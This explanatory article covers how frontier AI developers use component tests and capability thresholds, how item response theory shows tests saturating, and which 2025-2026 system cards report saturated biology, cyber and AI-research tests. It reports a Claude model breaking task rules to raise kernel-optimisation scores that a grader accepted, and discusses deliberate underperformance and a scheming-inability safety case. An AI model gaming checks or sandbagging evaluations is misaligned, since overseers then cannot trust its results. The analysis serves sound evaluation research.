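# Saturated capability tests and what they can still show about dangerous AI models

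## What are component tests, and how do they support a claim that a model is not dangerous?

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause severe harm, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, either on its own or by helping someone else. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, run these tests before a release and report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the new model and explains the safety decisions behind it. Many of the tests are component tests, which are short tasks or question sets that each measure one skill or piece of knowledge needed to cause harm. Developers score groups of them together as component batteries, and for some years a low score on a battery counted as evidence that a model was safe to release.

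### From a feared harm to a capability threshold

A test score means little until developers decide which abilities call for extra protection, which they do in published safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version was built on if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

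To write such a commitment, a developer can start from the harm and work backwards. For the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen, the developer would ask who might attempt it, what stops them today, and what help from a model would remove that obstacle. A description of that help becomes the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the term as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. Thresholds also depend on the actor. The policy's two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differ mainly in whom the model helps.

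Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, protects against misuse and against theft of the model by attackers without state backing. Crossing the CBRN-3 threshold requires ASL-3, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, whose safeguards it had not yet specified. The numbers do not always match, since AI R&D-4, a threshold for automated AI research, required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

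Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, "ASL" refers only to safeguards already in place, and new thresholds have replaced the old ones. Anthropic's system cards shorten the two weapons thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2. These labels also appear in the public notes *CB Threat Models* and in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

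| Anthropic's threshold | Policy | Ability that it marks |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons |
| CBRN-4 | 2025 | Substantially strengthening the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams |
| AI R&D-4 | 2025 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
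| AI R&D-5 | 2025 | Dramatically accelerating the growth in effective computing power (more hardware and better algorithms) behind AI models |
| CB-1 | 2026 | Much the same help as CBRN-3, for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | 2026 | Standing in for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |
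| Automated R&D | 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation |

The last of these is no longer hypothetical. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has observed.

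Other developers use different names for the same kind of threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called High and, above it, one called Critical. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared eight developers' safety tests on models from 2025, reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and names them by field and type of danger. For example, Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns help to human attackers, and Cyber Autonomy Level 1 concerns a model working alone. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may be near a level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the level itself.

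### Component tests and end-to-end tasks

Developers cannot directly test whether a model meets one of these thresholds, such as being able to "substantially strengthen a state weapons programme", so they measure abilities that stand in for the threshold. They have to choose how much of the work each test should cover.

Suppose a developer wants to test a model's knowledge of how biologists insert a gene into harmless bacteria to make them glow. A component test might be a multiple-choice question that describes one step that went wrong and lists four possible causes. An end-to-end task would require the whole protocol, including the gene, the carrier DNA, every reaction in order with its quantities and temperatures, the controls, and a way to check that the bacteria took up the gene. A program can mark the multiple-choice answer instantly, but an expert has to read the protocol.

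Mistakes also affect end-to-end tasks more than component tests. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time does very well on single questions, but if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will produce a faultless ten-step protocol only about 60% of the time. The end-to-end task also requires the model to notice which step needs attention, which the wording of a multiple-choice question reveals.

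Real batteries fall at various points between these two. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faults in laboratory instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, covers multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions about single steps, and longer tasks in which the model uses search and bioinformatics tools. Anthropic also used expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, and uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model. In one trial, participants had to write a detailed protocol for synthesising a difficult virus.

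Cybersecurity tests show a similar range in length. The typical component test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, where the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden piece of text. Longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The Future of Life Institute lists ranges of 25 to 50 machines among Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How much a task must cover to count as end-to-end is a matter of degree. A test of protocol writing is end-to-end for planning but only a component test for producing anything. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer by Carter Musheno for CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes a finding on each kind of task. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with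 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

### The inability argument

Developers used component tests mainly to argue that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a January 2025 article in Transformer, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning was that a model that does poorly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. This inability argument has two premises and a conclusion.

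1. To bring about the harm, or to help a given person bring it about, the model needs skill S.
2. The model fails tests of S.
3. So the model cannot bring about the harm or give that help.

The argument works because S is a necessary skill, and a model without it cannot produce the outcome, however strong its other skills are. A student must be able to pick the right enzyme to write the glowing-bacteria protocol, but a student who can do so may still get the quantities wrong or leave out the controls. Similarly, passing a test of S removes one reason to believe a model is harmless, but does not show that it is dangerous.

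Each premise needs support from outside the test. The first depends on correctly understanding how the harm would happen, including what the people involved can already do. Musheno compares an actor's resources to a ladder with missing rungs that a model may add. A trained virologist does not need a model to explain basic laboratory methods, so a model's ignorance of those methods is little evidence of safety if it could help the same person with something harder. For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a compelling case that the company had identified the most likely and consequential routes to harm, and that no untested route carried substantial risk.

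The second premise can be false because a model may fail a test for reasons other than lack of skill. Safety training may make it refuse, the prompt may be poor, or the test may be faulty. Anthropic therefore committed to testing models without their safety mechanisms and to accounting for the software tools, extra training and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. A low score from a careless test is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, and readers can't tell from the score alone how careful the test was.

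Even a sound conclusion that a model is not dangerous can become outdated, since a later version of the model, or the same model with better tools, may succeed where the original failed. The 2025 policy called for new checks after six months of accumulated improvements in technique, or sooner if the model became notably better on automated tests. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

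### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

Anthropic divided its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 into two types. Most were rule-out evaluations, which are meant to establish that a model falls below a capability threshold. The developer sets a score, called the rule-out bar, and a model that stays below it does not yet have the ability of concern. Rule-in evaluations are meant to identify a model that has crossed the threshold, and they usually require a higher and more consistent level of performance.

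According to Anthropic, crossing a rule-out bar means that the test is "no longer useful to rule out the presence of that capability", not that the model is above the threshold. The inability argument is one-way in the same sense, which is why a top score on a set of component tests is little evidence of how dangerous a model is. Rule-in results do not settle the matter automatically either, because Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who weigh all the evidence.

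Anthropic set two thresholds for its pair of long-form virology tasks. A score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 level of concern, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. On the influenza task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.5%. The scores fall on either side of the upper threshold, but few people would conclude from them that the newer model was safe and the older one dangerous. Thresholds like these are better treated as prompts for judgement than as sharp boundaries in ability.

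The rule-out approach was especially convenient for AI research, where the threshold describes a whole job. Anthropic decided in 2025 that it could rule out both of its AI R&D thresholds by testing for an easier checkpoint, the ability to complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. A model that fails this test cannot replace a researcher, but one that passes may still be far from doing so. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the company stressed that AI R&D-4 requires robust competence over long stretches of work, well beyond most of the short tasks an entry-level researcher does.

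### Why developers relied on component batteries

Cost and speed largely explain the choice of component tests. Transformer noted that expert red-teaming is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and an uplift trial requires recruiting participants and giving them time to work. A question set requires neither and involves no dangerous materials.

Automated tests are also quick enough to repeat. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, or intermediate versions, and reported the highest score that any of them achieved. Red-teaming and uplift trials took too long to repeat this way, so the company ran them on an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training. It then compared automated scores to argue that this snapshot matched the released model in the relevant abilities, so the slower, more realistic evidence also relied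 in part on the component tests.

Component tests also appealed to developers as a way to compare models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all drew on LAB-Bench, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all used a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. However, the Future of Life Institute lists an open-ended adaptation of ProtocolQA at OpenAI and a multiple-choice version at Google DeepMind, while xAI used only the text questions from the virology test. Scores from different companies are therefore hard to compare. Comparisons between successive models from one developer are more reliable, provided that the test stays the same and scores can still rise.

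Models can quickly approach expert scores on a component test. FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on the benchmark's questions about faulty laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access.

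## Why does a maxed-out test stop separating models near a threshold from models far past it?

Once a model matches the experts on a component test, it no longer fails the test of skill S, and the inability argument loses its second premise. As Transformer pointed out, the developer then needs another way to show that the model is safe. The developer also can't tell from the scores how far the model is from a capability threshold, because a model just below the threshold and one far beyond it can both get top scores.

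### What a failure and a pass are worth

A test result is evidence about whether a model is above or below a threshold if that result is more probable in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result for a model above the threshold divided by its probability for a model below. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is below. Engineers use similar reasoning to argue that other critical systems are safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes comparing how likely a piece of evidence is if a safety claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false.

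Suppose 98% of models above the threshold would pass a biology quiz, because the harm requires the knowledge it tests, but only 20% of models below the threshold would pass. A failure is then strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, with a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.80, or 0.025. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is above the threshold, the odds are 0.25 (20 to 80). Multiplying by 0.025 gives odds of 0.00625, so the probability falls to about 0.6%.

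Now suppose AI models improve until 90% of those below the threshold also pass. A pass then has a ratio of 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, and raises the reviewer's suspicion only from 20% to 21%. Earlier, when most models below the threshold failed, a pass had a ratio of 4.9 and would have raised it to 55%. The questions and the threshold are the same, but the reviewer would now expect almost any recent model to pass. So a pass is informative only as long as models below the threshold tend to fail.

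The value of a failure depends on a different assumption, that dangerous models hardly ever fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a version of this as a key premise of many safety arguments. If refusals, weak prompting or deliberate underperformance caused 30% of models above the threshold to fail the quiz, a failure would have a ratio of only 0.375 even in the earlier period. The reviewer's suspicion would fall only to about 9%, instead of 0.6%.

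### A worked example with forty questions

A pass mark throws away information, since a model that barely passes and one that answers everything correctly get the same result. A full score contains more detail, and item response theory describes how much. It is a family of statistical models from educational testing that treats each answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. The commonly used two-parameter version gives the probability P of a correct answer as

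P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) explains, the chance of a correct answer is exactly one half.

The theory also gives the information that a question provides about ability, which is a²P(1 − P). The term P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. A tester learns nothing new from a question that the model was certain to get right or wrong. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) shows that the information from a whole test is the sum over its questions, if answers are independent for a given ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that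 sum.

Suppose three models take a 40-question test in which every question has a discrimination of 2, and the capability threshold is an ability of 2. The models' abilities are 1.8 (just below the threshold), 2.2 (just above it) and 5 (far past it). The table compares an easy version of the test, where every question has difficulty 0, with a hard version, where every question has difficulty 2.

| Model's ability | Easy test: expected score out of 40 | Easy test: chance of a perfect score | Easy test: standard error of ability | Hard test: expected score out of 40 | Hard test: standard error of ability |
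|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 38.9 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 2.2 | 39.5 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 24 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 0.998 | 12 | 40 | 1.6 |

On the easy test, the three models' expected scores are within about one question of each other. The model at ability 2.2 is 1.8 times as likely to get a perfect score as the model at 1.8, so a perfect score is weak evidence about which side of the threshold a model is on. At higher abilities, the ratio approaches 1. A model at ability 3 would get a perfect score 91% of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes it from the model at 5.

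The standard errors lead to the same conclusion. For a model exactly at the threshold, the standard error on the easy test is about 0.6, three times the gap between the threshold and either of the two nearby models. For the model at 5, it is about 12, so the test places no useful upper limit on that model's ability. A perfect score gives no finite best estimate of ability, because the probability of getting every question right keeps rising as ability rises.

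Analysts usually deal with this by assuming, before they see any answers, which abilities are plausible. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which fits the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, assumes a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Under that assumption, any model with a perfect score on the easy test gets an estimated ability of about 1.87. The model at 5 would come out just below the threshold, and its estimate would depend far more on the analyst's assumption than on the model's performance.

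Still, the easy test was a good rule-out evaluation for weaker models. A model at ability 0 would score about 20, whereas a model at the threshold would score 30 or lower only about twice in a billion attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that inability arguments are conservative only when developers demonstrate a large margin of safety. The easy test can demonstrate such a margin for the model at ability 0, which is more than twelve standard errors from the threshold, but not for the model at 1.8, which is less than half a standard error from it. The test therefore becomes less precise as the margin shrinks and precision matters more.

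The hard test separates the two nearby models. They score about 16 and 24, with chance variation of about three questions either way, and a score of 16 is roughly 25 times as probable from the model at 1.8 as from the model at 2.2. Harder questions extend a test's range, but the test still has an upper limit. The model at 5 clearly stands apart from both, but it gets a perfect score 91% of the time, so the hard test cannot separate it from a model at 8.

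Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build the same pattern into an economic model of benchmarks. They assume that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and that it stops doing so once models have effectively seen it in training. A question far too hard for every model is no more useful than one far too easy. Keeping a test informative therefore means continually writing questions near the frontier, which they expect to become more expensive because few experts can write them. Their argument is theoretical, so it explains why tests would stop separating models but does not measure how quickly this happens.

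The worked example is simpler than real tests, whose questions differ in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of its benchmarks, though those benchmarks counted safe responses as correct and so measured behaviour more than dangerous skill. A blunt question with a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0 gives almost 100 times as much information about a model at ability 5 as the sharper questions on the easy test, because even strong models sometimes miss it. A test that mixes blunt and sharp questions would therefore lose its ability to separate strong models more gradually than the example suggests.

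The two-parameter model also ranks all test-takers in a single order. A language model with higher ability always has a higher predicted chance of success on every question, according to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). But one language model may be better at virology and another at chemistry, and a single ability score would hide which is closer to a given weapons threshold.

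The biggest simplification is placing the threshold at 2. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ability scale has no natural origin or unit, so analysts fix both by convention. A capability threshold describes how much a model helps people in the world, for example by standing in for a scarce specialist. To place that threshold on a test's scale, a developer would need to know how well a model that gives this much help would score, and they can't learn that from the test alone.

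### What the loss of one test does to a safety case

Developers rarely rely on a single test. They combine several in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected the earliest safety cases to argue that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and developers to need other arguments once models crossed the thresholds. Likelihood ratios show how much weaker such a case can become when one test saturates.

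Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above a biology threshold. The model then does badly on a question set (a likelihood ratio of 0.1), and expert red-teaming finds that it gives little useful help (a likelihood ratio of 0.3). If the two results are independent, the reviewer multiplies the starting odds of 0.25 by both ratios and gets 0.0075, or a probability of about 0.7%.

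The next model gets nearly every question right, so the question set now has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only the red-teaming result reduces the odds, from 0.25 to 0.075. The remaining probability is about 7%, ten times higher than before, although the developer has found no direct sign of danger. If the red-teaming had become uninformative instead, the figure would have been 2.4%. In this example, the cheap automated test lowered the odds more than the expensive red-teaming did, so losing it weakens the safety case more.

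Even 7% may be too low. The new model is presumably more capable than the old one, so the reviewer has reason to start out more suspicious. If the reviewer starts at 40%, the same red-teaming result lowers the estimate to about 17%.

#### When the results are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among models on the same side of the threshold, a low score on one test does not make a low score on the other more likely. Tests of the same model often violate this condition. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for individual questions, where even at a fixed ability, success on one question may predict success on another if both depend on some further factor. For a safety case, that factor could be poor prompting on all the tests, a tendency to refuse biology questions, or deliberate underperformance.

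Even a rare shared cause of poor results can substantially weaken the combined evidence from two tests. Suppose every model below the threshold would do badly on both the question set and the red-teaming, and 5% of models above it would do badly on both because of a shared cause. If the individual ratios are still 0.1 and 0.3, the combined ratio is about 0.06, twice the 0.03 from multiplying them, and the reviewer is left with 1.6% instead of 0.7%. If the red-teaming only measured what the question set had already measured, it would add nothing, and the figure would be 2.4%. Overlapping tests are also likely to saturate together, because an improvement in the skill they share raises both scores. A developer that counts on the red-teaming to hold the figure at 7% is assuming that it measures something different from the question set.

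Reviewers have been reluctant to put numbers on these judgements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that severe harm would require both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that the model lacked these abilities. The reviewers asked whether each body of test evidence was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They left likelihood ratios out of their main text because the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

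The reviewers' verbal ratings gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked this ability in actual use. They also judged the stealth tests to be less independent than their number suggested. The percentages in the example above are likewise meant to show which parts of a safety case matter most, since no one has measured a 0.1 or a 0.3 for a real test battery the way an engineer measures a valve's failure rate.

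### Saturation at the maximum and saturation past the bar

The easy test in the worked example saturates in the most obvious sense, since nearly every answer is correct. But a test can also stop supporting an inability claim once scores pass the rule-out bar, even if models still get many questions wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored about 66% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, and about 48% on a virology test on which experts averaged 22%. A stronger model could still score well above these results, so developers could still use both tests to compare models. However, a developer that had set its rule-out bar at the experts' average could no longer use the virology test to argue that the model lacked expert knowledge.

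Suppose that the developer using the hard test from the worked example does not know where the threshold is, and cautiously sets its rule-out bar at 10 correct answers out of 40. The model at ability 1.8 scores about 16, which is past the bar, although the model is slightly below the threshold. The test still measures this model well, with a standard error of 0.16, but the developer has no justified interpretation of the score because it only worked out what scores below 10 would mean.

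The two kinds of saturation therefore need different remedies. If models are at the maximum score, the developer needs harder questions, and knowing exactly where the threshold lies would not make the old scores useful again. If models are past the bar but still spread out, harder questions would help very little, and the developer needs evidence that connects scores to real-world harm, such as an uplift trial. That evidence might justify a higher bar or show that the model has crossed the threshold.

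Anthropic had reached the second situation on AI research by February 2026. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to simply rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it based that conclusion mainly on other evidence.

Even a test's maximum can be hard to identify, because faulty answer keys may put the practical ceiling well below 100%. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude that no single raw score marks saturation on every test. They treat saturation as a loss of range in scores among the models of interest, which often, but not always, happens near the top of the scale.

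### How often general benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is a systematic study of saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It covers ordinary benchmarks, not tests of dangerous abilities. Most of the 60 appeared in at least five reports from major developers, and the researchers added the rest to cover features such as languages other than English.

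They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not approaching that level, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) conference slides on the same study give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

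To measure the degree of saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R is the gap in standard errors. The index S runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the gap shrinks. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and means the best and fifth-best models are less than about 0.6 standard errors apart. At 0.9, which counts as very high, they are less than a third of a standard error apart.

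By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index uses the best observed score in place of the test's actual ceiling, so five models clustered around 40% can produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading such clusters as a sign that models have solved the task.

#### How far the labels move

The count of 29 depends on choices in the formula, especially how it treats test size. In the standard formula, the error shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with n raised to a power α, which they set to 0.5, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would have almost no estimated error. At that setting, a benchmark with 400 questions is treated as if it had 20.

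Suppose the best model scores 95% on such a benchmark and the fifth best scores 93%. The index is then 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. With α set to 1, so that all 400 questions count, the index drops to 0.24, which is in the low group. With α set to 0, it rises to nearly 1. The same scores can therefore count as very high or low saturation depending on α, which has no uniquely correct value.

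Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this mattered across their whole collection by changing one setting at a time and comparing the results with their default.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that stayed in the same saturation group |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the top three models instead of the top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Set α to 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Set α to 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

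The order of the benchmarks is quite stable, so the study gives good grounds for calling one benchmark more saturated than another. The group labels are much less stable, although Akhtar and colleagues report that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring group. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is best treated as a result of the study's default settings.

#### Which design choices predicted saturation

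Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties that might protect a benchmark from saturation. In a regression that considered the properties together, age and test set size had the most consistent effects, with older benchmarks tending to be more saturated and larger ones less so. The trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. The saturated share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old.

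The finding on size is weaker evidence than it first appears that large benchmarks last longer, because part of the relationship is built into the index. A larger test set has a smaller estimated error, which makes R larger and S smaller even if the scores are identical. The relationship still reflects a real advantage, since more questions allow finer comparisons.

Several common safeguards made no reliable difference. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49 for English-only ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The study is a snapshot of leaderboards,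 so it cannot establish that any of these properties made a benchmark last.

#### Why the index does not answer the safety question

Akhtar and colleagues measure whether a test can tell the leading models apart. A developer making an inability claim wants to know where a single model stands relative to a capability threshold, and a test can be useful for one of these purposes but not the other.

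A 400-question test of a dangerous skill might have a well-justified rule-out bar of 50%. If the five best models all score between 20% and 24%, the index is about 0.91, which means very high saturation, but the test still supports the claim that all five are below the threshold. If they score between 60% and 95%, the index is close to 0 and the test looks useful as a benchmark, but it can't rule out the dangerous ability for any of them because all five are past the bar.

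The study also covers few of the tests that matter for such claims. Its 60 benchmarks include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic and OpenAI have used to assess biological abilities, but not LAB-Bench, CyberGym or the virology troubleshooting test. For those three, the evidence has to come from the developers' own reports, which compare the scores with any cutoffs the companies had set.

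## How often have frontier assessments reached this state?

In January 2025, two researchers warned that developers would soon be unable to argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI evaluations, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would instead claim that a model cannot do dangerous things while people watch it very closely. They would then have to test their countermeasures as well as the model's abilities.

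Developers have since reported in some system cards which tests no longer help them, so readers can check part of this forecast by counting.

### The counting rule and the tally

Each entry in the tally is one model release in one of three risk domains (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI research). An entry counts if the developer calls a test saturated or no longer useful for ruling out a threshold. It also counts if the model scores past the developer's own bar for ruling out a threshold, unless the developer already treats such models as having crossed that threshold. One qualifying test is enough. The tally also notes whether the model scored near the test's maximum or past the developer's bar.

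The tally has twelve entries, covering four models released between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the fourth model. The tally excludes Google's Gemini models, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and everything released after March 2026, so it can't give a rate for the whole industry.

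| Release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Counted: past the bar on one test and half of another | Not counted | Counted: past the bar |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Counted: past the bar | Counted: near the maximum on the main test | Counted: past the bar |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Not counted | Borderline: "close to saturating" | Counted: past the bar |
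| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Borderline: above experts on one test | Counted: past the bar | Not counted |

Seven of the twelve entries count, two are borderline and three do not. In six of the seven, the scores are past a bar but mostly not near the maximum. Only the cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of a scale.

Two borderline entries would count under a looser reading of the rule, bringing the total to nine. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.6 as close to saturating its cyber tests and said again that those tests could no longer track progress. OpenAI was already treating its models as High in biology and chemistry, so it was no longer trying to rule out that level for GPT-5.4.

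### November 2025: the AI research tests give out

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first of the four models to pass the bars on Anthropic's AI research tests. Anthropic said it had previously relied on automated tests with well-defined tasks to rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. The first of its two suites of these tests contains six tasks in which the model improves machine-learning code, trains small models or writes a compiler. Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need to reach many of the scores.

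The second suite contains scaled-down versions of research projects by Anthropic's own staff, and the company combines the results into one weighted score. It set the threshold at 0.6, low enough to be confident that any model scoring below it had not reached AI R&D-4. A third test covers an easier checkpoint, doing software tasks that take two to eight hours. It uses 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports, and the threshold is solving half of them.

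| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (low-level code), best result | 100× | 252× | 190× with the standard scaffold, 427× with an experimental one |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Getting a weaker model to do better on a text-based task, best score | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 12 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
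| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Second suite, weighted score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard SWE-bench problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 passed the bar on most of the first suite, and Anthropic concluded that the suite was no longer useful as rule-out evidence. It also stressed that the model had "just barely reached" its benchmark bars. That description fits the second suite, where the margin was 0.004 and another run could easily have reversed the result, but it doesn't fit the language-model training task, where the model achieved about four times the required speed-up, or the kernel task, where it achieved two and a half times the required speed-up.

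The model still fell short on two tests in the first suite, the hard version of the forecasting task and the compiler's complex tests, for which Anthropic put the bar at about 40 hours of human work. It also solved too few of the hard SWE-bench problems to pass, although those problems belong to an easier threshold than the two suites do. The bars don't form a single scale, because Anthropic set each one separately, by comparison with a different expert solution or pass rate. These results therefore don't show that the model had reached AI R&D-4 but missed the checkpoint below it.

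Anthropic also found that two variants of the kernel task, which forbade certain kinds of optimisation, had stopped measuring what it wanted. Its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and prompts it to continue, repeatedly encouraged the model to look for further improvements, and the model often broke the rules to find them. The grader accepted these solutions, so high scores reflected the model's willingness to ignore instructions as well as its skill. Anthropic dropped both variants, which recent Claude models had already saturated, and kept the unrestricted version.

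The biology results were less clear. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the lower bar on three of six short computational biology tasks, the same three that earlier models had passed. It also beat human experts on a test of bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic data, scoring 73.2% against their 62.3% on the questions both attempted. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to speed up basic biology was unlikely to reach CBRN-4, the threshold for strengthening state weapons programmes. After the bioinformatics result, the company could no longer use that reasoning, although it regarded the result as only an early signal.

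In November, Anthropic did not claim that any of its cybersecurity tests were saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged an 82% success rate on first attempts at the problems it tried from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. It was also the first Claude model to complete one of Anthropic's simulated network attacks without assistance.

### February 2026: all three domains at once

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first of the four models for which Anthropic reported saturation in every domain. The previous model had already saturated the AI research suites, but saturation in biology and cyber was new. The table gives the scores from the two domains that changed most.

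| Test | Point of comparison | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short computational biology tasks past the lower bar, out of 6 | Lower bar on each task | 3 | 6 |
| Creative biology questions | 14%, from biology PhDs on some of the questions | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | 47.7% | 48.3% |
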